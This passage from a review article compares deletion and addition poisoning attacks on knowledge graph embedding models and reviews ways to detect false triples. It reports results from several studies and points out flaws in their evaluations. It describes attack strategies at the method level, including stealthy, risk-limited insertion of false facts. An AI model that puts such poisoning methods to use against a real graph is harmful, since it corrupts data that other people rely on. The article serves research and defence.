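Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to TransE's use of hierarchies, where a deletion breaks the link between two levels but an addition with the same relation leaves the hierarchy usable. They list the relations of all 15 targets and of the triples ranked most influential by cosine similarity. They regard every target's relation as hierarchical. Eight targets linked a word's meaning to its subject area, three linked a whole to a part, and the others linked a group to a member or a kind to an instance.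 In 13 of the 15 cases, the influential triple had the same relation as the target.

They conclude that the additions, which keep the influential triple's relation, strengthen the hierarchy they were meant to break. This fits the weak result for cosine similarity and suggests why random additions did comparatively well, since they bring in arbitrary relations that may contradict the entity's level in the hierarchy. But the fixed relation can't be the whole problem, because the sampling attack of Zhang and colleagues can use any relation and still left MRR at 0.81. The sample is also very small. Fifteen targets give 30 rankings, one for each missing subject and one for each missing object, and 17 of these were still at rank 1 after random additions, compared with 20 after the additions chosen with influence functions.

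### How much of the drop happens without an attack

Targets that ranked first by luck can lose first place whenever the model is retrained. If the correct answer and a rival have nearly equal scores, retraining may reverse their order about half the time, which lowers the average reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.75 even when no training facts are added or deleted. In a random sample of test triples, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, other correct answers that narrowly came second will move up and roughly offset this drop.

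Retraining on the unedited graph would control for this effect, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bhardwaj and colleagues report doing so. The closest substitute in the 2021 experiments is a random edit anywhere in the graph. On FB15k-237, random edits left the MRR of the three multiplicative models between 0.63 and 0.68, so most of the reported 44% to 47% drop after the best deletions on that graph had little to do with which triple was deleted.

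Betz and colleagues traced part of this loss to the filter. Before the attack, the evaluation excluded from the ranking every other answer recorded in the training, validation or test data. After the attack, it stopped excluding the deleted triples and all test triples except the targets. Thousands of true answers in FB15k-237 could therefore be ranked against the targets. When they applied the new filter to a ComplEx model without retraining it, its MRR on the targets fell from 1.00 to 0.756. With the attack and retraining included, it fell to 0.619, so nearly two-thirds of the drop came from the change of filter.

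Their revised test keeps the original filter after deletions. After additions, the filter also excludes the inserted triples, because otherwise a model that had simply memorised a false triple would seem to have demoted the target. Results varied substantially from run to run, so they averaged five runs. They also added the missing control, running it separately for the deletion and addition experiments, which is why the table gives two values for it.

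| MRR on targets | Retraining only | Random deletion | Best deletion | Random addition | Best addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.981, 0.983 | 0.890 | 0.272 | 0.982 | 0.874 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.992, 0.993 | 0.916 | 0.237 | 0.995 | 0.876 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.998, 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.999 | 0.878 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.853, 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.814 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
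| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.865, 0.870 | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.870 | 0.828 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.821, 0.820 | 0.818 | 0.775 | 0.788 | 0.779 |

The 2021 results on WN18RR replicate very well. Retraining alone barely lowers MRR, the best deletions leave it between 0.17 and 0.27, and the best additions leave it at about 0.88. The one exception is deletion by cosine similarity against ConvE, which lowered MRR to 0.87 in 2021 but left it at 0.98 in the five new runs. Betz and colleagues left out TransE, so they did not recheck the odd result for additions against that model.

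On FB15k-237, deletions and additions both have little effect beyond that of retraining. For ComplEx, the drop is 19%, compared with 44% in 2021, and retraining alone accounts for about 15 of those 19 points. The best deletions ended up 0.04 to 0.05 below retraining alone, and the best additions 0.02 to 0.04 below it. The two control values for ComplEx differ by 0.012 although neither involved an edit, so the differences between the best deletion and the best addition for DistMult (0.011) and ConvE (0.004) could easily be due to chance.

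Some evidence still suggests that deletion is stronger. Betz and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing edits on three models. On FB15k-237, deletions did more damage than additions in 20 of the 24 combinations of method and model. The combinations share targets and models, so they are not 24 independent tests. Three of the four exceptions involve ConvE, where even random additions lowered MRR to 0.788, well below the control. It isn't clear why random additions hurt ConvE but not the other two models.

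### How the choice of targets changes the result

The results of CRIAGE's addition attacks can vary widely with the choice of targets. Pezeshkpour and colleagues attacked either all the test triples or the 100 correct predictions with the smallest lead over the next candidate. In the strongest version of the attack, CRIAGE estimates for each target whether one false triple would lower the target's score more than another would raise the next candidate's, and adds the one with the larger estimated effect.

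| Fall in Hits@1, percentage points | All test triples, random additions | All test triples, CRIAGE | Least certain 100, random additions | Least certain 100, CRIAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO3-10, DistMult | 2.1 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 50.7 |
| YAGO3-10, ConvE | 2.8 | 9.3 | 17.0 | 45.2 |
| WN18, DistMult | 2.0 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 27.3 |
| WN18, ConvE | 3.2 | 14.2 | 10.3 | 21.6 |

The same attack on the same DistMult model lowered Hits@1 by 10.1 points over all the YAGO3-10 test triples and by 50.7 points over the least certain ones. Part of the gap comes from the different starting scores. Hits@1 started at only 37.0% on the full test set, so a fall of 10.1 points was 27% of the largest possible drop, while the uncertain targets started at 100%. The model also ranked the uncertain targets first by very small margins, so retraining alone would probably move several of them out of first place.

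Subtracting the effect of random additions still leaves a large difference for DistMult on YAGO3-10, 8.0 points against 38.3. For ConvE on WN18, the figures are 11.0 and 11.3, so random additions account for the apparent weakness of uncertain predictions in that row.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used deletions to explain predictions and did not run them in this test. The 50.7 points therefore can't show that additions are stronger than deletions, even when compared with the 11% drop for additions on WN18RR. A deletion would probably also do more damage to targets with a small lead. The effect of an attack also depends on the relation. On YAGO3-10, both models were more robust to attacks on affiliations, while DistMult was more vulnerable to attacks on marriages and on which team a person plays for.

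Requiring targets to rank first also favours WN18RR triples whose reverse is in the training data, and Betz and colleagues found many of these among their targets. Deletion might have a much smaller lead if targets were drawn at random.

### A weak edit or a weak search

The low figures for additions could mean that false triples do little harm, or that nobody has found the harmful ones among so many candidates.

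The history of deletion attacks is a reason for caution. For DistMult on WN18RR, Zhang and colleagues' deletion attack left MRR at 0.88 when Bhardwaj and colleagues ran it, no better than random deletion, and CRIAGE's left it at 0.73. Judged by the methods of 2019, a single deletion would have seemed a modest threat. Deleting triples chosen by simple similarity measures later lowered MRR to 0.25. If the choice of triple matters this much among eight or nine candidates, it could matter at least as much among hundreds of thousands.

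Two rather different searches for additions gave similar results on WN18RR. The entity-replacement attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues reached 0.86 to 0.89, and the rule-based attack of Betz and colleagues reached 0.87 to 0.88. But both attacks copy a supporting triple and change one of its entities, so the similar results are better evidence about this kind of addition than about additions in general.

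The symmetry attack that Bhardwaj and colleagues built on decoys left DistMult's MRR on WN18RR at 0.57, compared with 0.86 after random additions near the target. This margin of 0.29 is about three times what corrupted copies achieved, so the search was clearly part of the problem. The margin is still less than half the 0.62 for deletion, even though each target received up to two additions instead of one deletion. The comparison with deletion is loose because the two experiments used different targets and very different numbers of edits.

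Retraining a model for each candidate edit on a small graph could settle the question, because it would separate the strength of the edit from the quality of the search. Nations has 14 entities and 56 relations, so only 784 triples could share a given target's object, and on average about 114 of them are already in the training data. Someone could add each of the remaining 670 or so in turn and retrain a small model to find the most harmful addition, then do the same for each deletion. Pezeshkpour and colleagues came close to this when they checked CRIAGE's accuracy, but they reported only rank correlations. Because Nations is so dense, the results would reveal little about WN18RR.

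The closest recent follow-up, by Li and colleagues in October 2025, also changes how the attack chooses triples. For deletions, a language model chooses among neighbouring triples that are close to the target in meaning. For additions, it chooses a replacement entity within three steps of the target, after a filter that favours entities central in the graph. The filter should help, since central entities tend to be well connected and their embeddings hard to move. Li and colleagues report that their attack beat the strongest earlier black-box method in most cases and was competitive with white-box attacks. But the added triple is still a corrupted copy of an influential one, so the experiment doesn't test whether another kind of false triple would do more damage.

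Li and colleagues also changed the targets, using only test triples that all four embedding models ranked first. They did this to reduce randomness, and it should remove many of the triples ranked first by chance, which made the older FB15k-237 figures so hard to interpret. But it may also introduce a bias, because a triple that four different models all rank first probably has unusually strong support in the graph. It could also leave very few targets on WN18RR, where TransE ranked only 15 test triples first in the 2021 experiments.

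## Experiments that attack accuracy across the whole graph

An attacker with no particular target needs far more edits, because the damage has to reach predictions all over the graph. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared untargeted deletions and additions with budgets of 5% to 25% of the training triples. A budget of 10% means about 27,200 edits on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR, compared with a few hundred at most in the one-edit tests on single predictions. Measured by Hits@10, deletion did more damage than addition to most models, but random deletions account for much of that damage, and the result partly reverses when measured by MRR.

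### Seven models the attacker cannot see

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on seven models of three kinds. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx are ordinary embedding models. R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks (GNNs), which calculate an entity's vector from those of its neighbours. RNNLogic and NCRL learn rules and use them to predict missing triples. The attacker has no access to the target model but uses NCRL to choose the edits, so when NCRL is the target, the attacker knows more about it than this setting implies.

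Zhao and colleagues also adapted two targeted deletion attacks from Bhardwaj and colleagues, using random training triples as stand-in targets and TransE as a stand-in model. On WN18RR, both attacks damaged six of the seven models less than random deletion did. A likely reason is that they delete the triples most similar to a stand-in target but leave that target in the training data, where it provides much the same evidence.

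### Deleting what the rules predict

To score deletions, Zhao and colleagues take the 50 most confident two-condition rules for each relation. They then find cases where the graph contains both conditions and the conclusion. In each case, only the conclusion triple receives a score, which is the rule's confidence. If several rules support a triple, the method combines their scores, for example by taking the mean or the maximum. The attacker then deletes the triples with the highest scores.

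For example, if the graph records Zoe Saldana's city of birth and that city's country, the rule about birthplaces supports (Zoe Saldana, bornIn, USA), and this triple becomes a candidate for deletion. Deleting such conclusions weakens the rule itself, whereas Betz and colleagues delete a fact that meets one of the rule's conditions, which cuts off a single prediction. Suppose the conditions hold for 1,000 people and the graph records the conclusion for 800 of them, a confidence of 0.8. Deleting 500 of these conclusions lowers the confidence to 0.3. If a model treats unrecorded triples as false, the deletions also create 500 counterexamples to a good rule. NCRL's confidence is a learned score rather than this ratio, but it should also fall.

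### Lost data and the attacker's skill

The table gives Hits@10 in percent at a budget of 10%. "Chosen" edits are those of the rule-based attack.

| Hits@10 | No edits | Random deletion | Chosen deletion | Random addition | Chosen addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 48.20 | 45.44 | 44.76 | 44.30 | 42.25 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 40.40 | 38.53 | 37.45 | 40.89 | 38.26 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 43.04 | 41.01 | 40.15 | 43.71 | 41.27 |
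| FB15k-237, R-GCN | 42.68 | 40.38 | 39.65 | 39.79 | 40.34 |
| FB15k-237, CompGCN | 53.30 | 49.42 | 49.22 | 52.62 | 53.03 |
| FB15k-237, RNNLogic | 48.52 | 45.31 | 38.09 | 47.93 | 47.46 |
| FB15k-237, NCRL | 54.12 | 53.99 | 48.43 | 49.85 | 49.16 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 49.90 | 45.20 | 42.39 | 47.13 | 43.17 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 52.94 | 48.28 | 44.94 | 51.55 | 47.65 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 55.82 | 51.16 | 47.42 | 54.48 | 52.41 |
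| WN18RR, R-GCN | 42.49 | 38.88 | 35.53 | 41.80 | 42.69 |
| WN18RR, CompGCN | 53.80 | 48.42 | 44.31 | 51.61 | 52.86 |
| WN18RR, RNNLogic | 52.49 | 46.62 | 36.34 | 50.03 | 42.73 |
| WN18RR, NCRL | 60.91 | 63.08 | 61.07 | 53.00 | 43.65 |

On WN18RR, the chosen deletions lowered DistMult's accuracy by 8.0 points, and random deletions lowered it by 4.7. The chosen additions lowered it by 5.3 points, and random additions by 1.4. Choosing the triples therefore added 3.3 points to the damage from deletion and 3.9 to the damage from addition, so deletion did more damage here only because it removed data.

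The other embedding models mostly show the same pattern. In five of the six combinations of embedding model and graph, choosing triples well helped addition more than deletion. On FB15k-237, it gained 2.1 to 2.6 points for addition and 0.7 to 1.1 for deletion. This is the reverse of the single-prediction results on WN18RR, where choosing the right triple made deletion far stronger. The size of the budget probably explains the difference. An attacker who must delete a tenth of the graph soon runs out of decisive triples, but there is a practically unlimited supply of false triples to add.

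The chosen additions did less damage to the GNNs than random additions did on both graphs. The choice of deletions mattered most for RNNLogic, which lost 10.3 points more on WN18RR with the chosen deletions than with random ones.

Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether they built the filter from the original or the edited graph, so the filter may account for some of the apparent loss from random deletion. Their tables also omit the variation between training runs. Random deletion raised NCRL's score on WN18RR by 2.2 points, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

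### Hits@10 and MRR disagree

Zhao and colleagues conclude that most models withstand addition better than deletion. By Hits@10, this holds in 12 of the 14 rows. By MRR, it holds in only nine, because all three embedding models on WN18RR change sides:

| MRR (%), WN18RR | No edits | Random deletion | Chosen deletion | Random addition | Chosen addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 20.20 | 18.33 | 17.89 | 18.67 | 15.36 |
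| DistMult | 39.31 | 35.50 | 33.44 | 39.59 | 24.43 |
| ComplEx | 44.86 | 40.06 | 38.67 | 44.01 | 33.32 |

The chosen additions cut DistMult's MRR by 38%, compared with 15% for the chosen deletions. The additions seem to have pushed many answers out of first place but not out of the top ten, as expected if the false triples raised a few decoys above each right answer. The composition attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which was designed to raise decoys, had a similar effect on DistMult in this test. It lowered MRR to 33.19 and left Hits@10 at 51.50, about the same as random additions did.

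The damage depends heavily on how the attacker builds the negative rules. When Zhao and colleagues picked the replacement relation at random instead of by correlation, DistMult's MRR on WN18RR stayed at 39.85.

Zhao and colleagues stress TransE on FB15k-237 as the exception and attribute it to blurred relation vectors, but the result depends on the rules behind the edits. With rules from NCRL, additions did more damage than deletions, leaving TransE's Hits@10 at 42.25 compared with 44.76. With rules from RNNLogic, the order reversed, with 43.87 after additions and 42.76 after deletions. In an experiment on the older FB15k in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021), adding noise triples amounting to twice the training set changed TransE's accuracy rather little, while DistMult and ComplEx lost much of theirs. These results don't support treating weakness to additions as a general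 property of TransE.

### How rule learners absorb false rules

NCRL on WN18RR is a more robust exception. Additions cut its Hits@10 from 60.91 to 43.65, while deletions left it at 61.07. When the edits were based on RNNLogic's rules, Hits@10 was 48.02 after additions and 63.24 after deletions.

NCRL learns to predict a triple's relation from the sequence of relations along another path between the same two entities. It doesn't use the entities' identities, so it can't fit a false triple by moving the vector of an obscure entity, as an embedding model can. Because the attacker derives the false triples from paths that exist in the graph, each one is a training example of a bad rule.

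Suppose a graph records which country each of 1,000 people studied in, and lists 100 of them as born in the country where they studied. The rule "born in the country where one studied" then has a confidence of 0.1. If the attacker adds 400 false triples that follow from the rule, its confidence rises to 0.5, and it now affects predictions for everyone whose place of study is in the graph. In a sparse graph, fewer true triples have a second path between their entities, so the false examples make up a larger share of the evidence for rules. This may be why NCRL lost 28% of its Hits@10 on WN18RR but only 9% on FB15k-237. After examining individual relations in the attacked graph, Zhao and colleagues suspect that NCRL had learned many confident but false rules for hypernym, WordNet's "is a kind of" relation.

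Random deletion harms rules much less. If each triple survives with probability 0.9, both conditions of a rule survive with probability 0.81, and the conditions and conclusion all survive with probability 0.729. The confidence of every rule falls to 0.729/0.81 = 0.9 of its old value, so the order of the rules stays the same.

RNNLogic also learns rules, but it lost 31% of its Hits@10 on WN18RR to the chosen deletions, more than any other model, while NCRL kept 100% of its score. Zhao and colleagues average the two and describe rule-based models as generally the most robust to deletion on that graph. However, the average in their table is 85% of the original score, the same as for the embedding models, and RNNLogic and NCRL each differ from it by about 15 percentage points.

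### Why graph neural networks need neighbours

A GNN uses each training triple both as an example of a true fact and as an edge for passing information from one entity to the other, so deleting a triple removes both. If an entity's vector were a plain average over its neighbours, losing one neighbour would remove 3% of the input for an average entity in FB15k-237, which has about 37 neighbours, and a quarter for one in WN18RR, which has four.

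The experiments support part of this account. As the budget grew, R-GCN's accuracy fell sharply under deletion, but under addition it held up better than any other model's on both graphs. Zhao and colleagues infer that GNNs rely heavily on density, but ordinary embeddings need density too. Randomly deleting 10% of the triples lowered Hits@10 on FB15k-237 by 5% for both R-GCN and DistMult, and on WN18RR by 8% for R-GCN and 9% for DistMult. In *KRACL* (2022), randomly removing triples from FB15k-237 also lowered the accuracy of every model, both CompGCN and the ordinary embeddings.

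The weak effect of additions on GNNs is harder to explain. True neighbours dilute the effect of a false one, but on WN18RR the false neighbour would still be one of only about five. Zhao and colleagues suggest only that GNNs may learn more robust representations.

### Missing triples and wrong triples without an attacker

Graphs built automatically from text have both gaps and errors, so researchers have also compared the effects of the two without an attacker in mind. Pujara, Augustine and Getoor (2017), in *Sparsity and Noise*, found that four embedding models did worse on such a graph than the extraction program's own confidence scores. To find out whether gaps or errors were the cause, they either removed random triples from FB15k, keeping at least one for every entity and relation, or corrupted triples by replacing an entity or the relation.

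Corruption lowered Hits@10 more than removal in all four models. Corrupting a triple deletes a true triple and puts a false one in its place, so the comparison shows that adding a random false triple does some damage beyond that of the deletion. It doesn't show whether adding a false triple alone does more damage than deleting a true one.

In another experiment, they removed 300,000 triples from FB15k, well over half of the training set, then added triples back with varying shares of errors and retrained TransE. Even when 90% of the added triples were corrupted, accuracy rose slightly. One true triple therefore raised accuracy slightly more than nine random false ones lowered it. Starting from a depleted graph favours this result, because each true triple matters more there, and in FB15k a restored triple may be the reverse of a test triple.

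*Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested random replacements on five models and five graphs, at rates from 1% to 64%. The replacements changed the subject or the relation but kept the object, so that (Einstein, bornIn, Ulm) might become (Laplace, bornIn, Ulm). On four of the graphs, nearly all models lost accuracy clearly only at rates of 32% or more, though two models had already declined considerably on FB15k-237 at 8%. On the fifth, an extract from NELL, a graph built from the web, replacements had almost no effect, and low rates helped some models, perhaps by preventing overfitting.

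These edits are milder than they sound because Kapoor and colleagues make the replacements inside each training batch. If they draw a new selection on every pass through the data, as their description suggests, a model still trains on each true fact in about 92 of 100 passes at a rate of 8%. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues take their baseline from a later paper by Kapoor's team, *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (2025). They describe that paper's attack as a random selection of triples, but they make the replacements permanent in the graph. At a rate of only 6%, this baseline lowered DistMult's MRR by 8% on FB15k-237 and by 12% on WN18RR. Neither design separates the effect of deletion from that of addition.

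### A newer test with equal budgets

The broadest comparison that does separate them is *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven graphs and six embedding models, with budgets of 2% to 10%. The method measures how far a triple's score lies above its strongest competition. For a triple (s, r, o), the margin is

margin = f(s, r, o) − b

where b is the score that only the top 1% of unrecorded objects for the same subject and relation exceed. The researchers delete triples from five different ranges of the margin, or add triples with a false object from five such ranges, and include a random selection each time. They report the largest drop in MRR among the six.

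At a budget of 10%, deletion reduced accuracy more than addition did in 41 of the 42 combinations of graph and model. The most damaging deletions usually had middling margins. Memariani and colleagues suggest that a model has barely learned the triples with low margins, and that other facts support those with high margins. Adding triples with high margins often raised MRR, in one case by 18%, probably because some of these supposedly false triples were true facts missing from the graph.

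Individual figures are less reliable because each is the most extreme of six results. For Keci, an algebraic relative of ComplEx, the largest drop on FB15k-237 rose from 12% at an 8% budget to 61% at a 10% budget, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of the extra deletions. But both kinds of edit had six attempts, so picking the most extreme result can hardly explain 41 cases out of 42.

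Set beside the MRR results of Zhao and colleagues, the new figures agree fairly well about deletion and not at all about addition:

| Fall in MRR on WN18RR, 10% budget | Deletion | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| DistMult, Zhao and colleagues | 15% | 38% |
| DistMult, Memariani and colleagues | 18% | 4% |
| ComplEx, Zhao and colleagues | 14% | 26% |
| ComplEx, Memariani and colleagues | 22% | 2% |

The training settings differ, but the kind of addition probably matters more. Memariani and colleagues corrupt one randomly sampled triple at a time, so their false triples share no pattern, whereas negative rules produce many false triples that repeat the same error. Scattered errors may harm an embedding model much less than a repeated one, which would also explain why random additions left DistMult's MRR unchanged.

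### What an equal number of edits makes comparable

With equal budgets, both attackers make the same number of changes, but the resulting training sets are very different. Deleting 10% leaves the model with 90% of the true triples and no false ones. Adding 10% keeps all the true triples but makes 9% of the training data false. At 25%, deletion leaves 75% of the true triples, while addition makes 20% of the training data false. Comparing each attack with random edits of the same kind controls for part of this difference.

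The effect of edits depends on how they are distributed as well as their number. When Pujara and colleagues removed half of FB15k's triples by deleting whole relations, Hits@10 was up to 60% higher than when they removed the same number at random.

Percentages from different studies may refer to different quantities. A 6% replacement rate, for example, combines 6% deletion with 6% addition. Kapoor and colleagues also ran an attack that reverses every label for a chosen pair of subject and relation, marking the recorded objects false and all others true. They estimate that applying this to 0.1% of the pairs in WN18RR inserts 3.5 million false triples, about 40 times the size of the training set. MRR fell almost to zero.

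## How easily each kind of edit can be detected

Attackers keep their budgets small partly to avoid notice. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most eight direct edits per target and expected this limit to make the attack unnoticeable. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) caps the number of inserted facts for the same reason. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues also assume that a small budget helps an attack get past fact checking and noise detection. Neither Zhang's nor Memariani's team tested this by running a detector.

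A defender may realise that someone has tampered with the graph, find the edited triples, or work out which prediction the attacker wanted to change, but doing one doesn't guarantee the others. If a file has one line fewer than yesterday, the defender can tell that a triple is gone but not which one. A defender who finds a false triple may take it for an ordinary mistake. According to *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025), about 26% of the triples in NELL, roughly 600,000, are wrong, so another hundred would hardly suggest an attack. Even at the 99% accuracy estimated for Freebase, FB15k-237 would contain about 2,700 ordinary errors.

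In the fraud example, an investigator who finds the false triple (Joe, holds, Account_9) in the graph can check it with the bank. If an attacker instead deletes (Joe, holds, Account_7), the investigator has no triple to check, and Joe's lack of a recorded account is not unusual under the open-world assumption. The deletion can be detected only if an earlier copy, an edit log or the original source survives, or if other facts make the absence of an account surprising.

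### Checks on types and sources

The simplest test of an inserted triple checks whether its subject and object have the types that the relation allows. This check would reject two of the three CRIAGE additions listed earlier, but it would accept (Victoria Wood, wasBornIn, Boulia Airport) if the schema only requires the object to be a place. Most of CRIAGE's additions are attempts to change the type of the target's object, so type checks should stop many of them, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues give no count.

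If a graph has no schema, a defender can flag any triple with an entity that appears nowhere else in the same position of that relation. This would catch most of the corrupted copies that Betz and colleagues' rule-based method produces, because it only inserts entities that are new to the position. But the check would also flag many true triples, because the average entity in WN18RR occurs in only about four training triples and so often appears only once in a given position of a relation. The decoy attack with (Ann, allied_with, Sam) passes both checks if Ann and Sam already have other allies.

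Checking a graph against sources can also expose false triples with correct types. *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption* (Liu, Liu and Hu, 2023) mentions one detector that looks for support on web pages and another that compares the graph with a second one curated by people. Checking a source against the graph can reveal deletions too. For example, a bank's list of account holders would show that Joe's account is missing from the graph. But the defender then has to go through the whole source instead of looking up each of the graph's triples in it.

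### CRIAGE as an error detector

Researchers rarely have reliable lists of the errors in a graph, so they plant errors to test detectors. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 recorded facts, added one random false triple to the neighbourhood of each, and retrained DistMult. They then used CRIAGE to estimate how much each fact's score would fall without each of its neighbours. They flagged the neighbour with the smallest estimated fall, assuming that a false triple does little to support the facts around it.

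| False triple identified | Random subject and relation, first guess | Random subject and relation, two guesses | Random subject only, first guess | Random subject only, two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.7% | 39.4% | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Lowest model score | 16% | 37% | 26% | 47% |
| CRIAGE | 42% | 62% | 55% | 76% |

CRIAGE identified the false fact on its first guess two to three times as often as chance, but the test was easier than detecting a real attack. A chance rate of 19.7% implies about five candidates per fact, and exactly one of them was always false. A defender of FB15k-237 would face about 19 triples with the same object and wouldn't know whether any of them was false.

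Picking the triple with the lowest score did slightly worse than chance when both the subject and the relation were random. DistMult had probably already learned many of the false triples, as in the earlier worked example, where retraining raised a false triple's probability from 0.05 to 0.80.

The planted triples were also random, and one chosen by an attacker could behave differently. Removing a false triple that lowers the target's score should raise that score, but the defender can't use this to find the triple, because the target isn't in the training data and the defender doesn't know what it is. The defender can only measure the effect on recorded facts, where the false triple may do little harm.

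### When the false triple looks plausible

Liu and colleagues tested detectors on three kinds of error. Random errors replace an entity or the relation at random. Similar errors replace the object with another that already occurs with the relation, favouring those with a similar description. These imitate mistakes such as (George Lopez, profession, Disc jockey), where the right answer is "Comedian". For what they call adversarial errors, the team trained TransE on part of the graph and took wrong answers from its top ten predictions for the rest.

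The detector CCA hides one entity of a triple and tries to reconstruct it twice, once from text descriptions with the language model BERT and once from neighbouring triples. It rates a triple as less reliable when the entity is hard to reconstruct or the two reconstructions disagree. KG-BERT judges triples by their text alone, while CAGED uses the graph's structure. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes how CAGED gives less weight to neighbours that look wrong and combines embeddings with contrastive learning, which trains a model to match different views of the same item.

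In each test, 5% of the triples were false, and each detector flagged the 5% it ranked most suspicious. The table shows the percentage of flagged triples that were false. Random flagging would average 5%.

| Flagged triples that were false | Random errors | Similar errors | Adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE's own scores | 72.6% | 30.4% | 12.5% |
| FB15k-237, CAGED | 75.8% | 33.1% | 12.6% |
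| FB15k-237, KG-BERT | 67.4% | 33.6% | 19.9% |
| FB15k-237, CCA | 76.8% | 45.3% | 24.0% |
| WN18RR, TransE's own scores | 43.4% | 35.1% | 31.4% |
| WN18RR, CAGED | 48.6% | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| WN18RR, KG-BERT | 80.6% | 63.3% | 59.9% |
| WN18RR, CCA | 80.7% | 65.7% | 54.5% |

On FB15k-237, the best detector found about three-quarters of the random errors but only a quarter of the adversarial ones. Some of the adversarial errors may be true facts missing from Freebase, which would make the detectors look worse than they are. On WN18RR, the two detectors that use text did much better than the two that rely on the graph. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the graph's sparsity, which leaves little structure to check a triple against.

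Nobody chose these triples to change a prediction, so "adversarial" is a slightly misleading word for them. They resemble the decoys that Bhardwaj and colleagues took from just below the target, while CRIAGE's additions with the wrong entity types are probably closer to the random errors. If so, the additions with the largest effect under CRIAGE's formula are also the easiest to find, and decoy attacks are harder to detect. Newer results on such triples are hard to find. A current language model would probably recognise more false facts about famous people than BERT does, but it would help less with private facts such as those about Joe's bank account.

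### False alarms in a small attack

An attacker with 100 targets may insert only 100 triples into FB15k-237, far fewer than the 16,321 errors in this test, but the number of true triples the detector can wrongly flag stays about the same. In the adversarial test, CCA wrongly flagged 4% of the true triples. At the rates from that test, it would find 24 of the attacker's 100 triples and raise about 10,900 false alarms. At its rates for random errors, it would find 77 of 100 and raise about 3,300 false alarms.

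A stricter threshold produces far fewer false alarms. In a test with equal numbers of all three kinds of error, 97% of the triples that CCA ranked in the most suspicious 1% were false, and these made up 19% of all the errors. At those rates, CCA would catch 19 triples from an attack that added 100 with the same mix of errors, and it would raise about 90 false alarms, few enough for a person to check. However, most of the 19 would probably be random errors, which an attacker can avoid adding.

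Deleting every flagged triple would damage the graph, because at the looser threshold a defender would remove 4% of the true triples along with a quarter of the plausible false ones. CCA's training procedure avoids this by giving suspicious triples less weight. Without the weighting, the share of flagged triples that were false fell from 53% to 50% on FB15k-237 and from 73% to 63% on WN18RR. Liu and colleagues measured only error detection, so the effect on link prediction after an attack is still unknown.

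### An attacker who limits the risk

Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, assume that the defender uses an embedding model to judge every new triple. They define the exposure risk of a false triple f as

ρ(f) = 1 − s(f)

where s(f) is the model's plausibility score for f before the attack. The risk of several triples is either the sum of their risks or the largest of them. A single triple with a score of 0.05 has a risk of 0.95. Two triples with scores of 0.6 have a risk of 0.8 by the sum and 0.4 by the maximum, so under either definition the attacker could afford both of them more easily than the one implausible triple.

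RATA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program picks a subject, then a relation, then an object, and repeats this until it has used up the risk budget. The reward depends on how far the target's score has fallen by the end, and is somewhat higher if the program has spread the risk over more triples. The table gives results for 100 targets that the original model rated highly plausible. The percentages are the share of the earlier attacks' total risk that RATA was allowed to take.

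| MRR on targets | No attack | Additions by Zhang and colleagues | CRIAGE | RATA, 70% | RATA, 80% | RATA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.33 | 0.27 | – | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| FB15k, DistMult | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| WN18, DistMult | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

RATA matched the additions of Zhang and colleagues at about 80% of the risk, but needed about 90% for targets that the model already rated as implausible. It did not quite match CRIAGE even at 100%. A reduction of a fifth is modest, and a defender would not necessarily catch a fifth fewer triples, because Banerjee and colleagues calculated the risk without running a detector.

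A defender is more likely to detect false triples by scoring new triples with a model trained on the older graph than with one trained on the edited graph. In the worked example, training raised the false triple's probability from 0.05 to 0.80, which lowered its exposure risk from 0.95 to 0.20.

Banerjee and colleagues left out deletions because, they write, research on ordinary graphs had found the removal of training samples "very easy to detect". They don't test this on a knowledge graph. The claim is reasonable if the defender has an earlier copy of the graph, but much less so if the defender has only the edited graph, which was already missing many true facts before the edit.

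### Comparing versions and signing the list

If an earlier copy is available, a program can compare it with the current triples and list every one that was deleted or added. Counting the triples would not reveal the edits made by Memariani and colleagues, who replace true triples with false ones and introduce no new entities or relations, so the totals stay the same.

Comparing two versions of a knowledge graph doesn't separate malicious changes from honest ones. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) describe a vandalism detector they built for Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that receives about ten edits per second. The system compares each revision with the one before it, lists what the editor inserted, changed or removed, and turns the list into text for a language model. A second model combines the language model's output with information about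 the editor to produce a risk score. When tested on random pairs of one reverted and one unreverted edit, the system scored the reverted edit higher about 92% of the time. Trokhymovych and colleagues don't break this figure down by type of edit.

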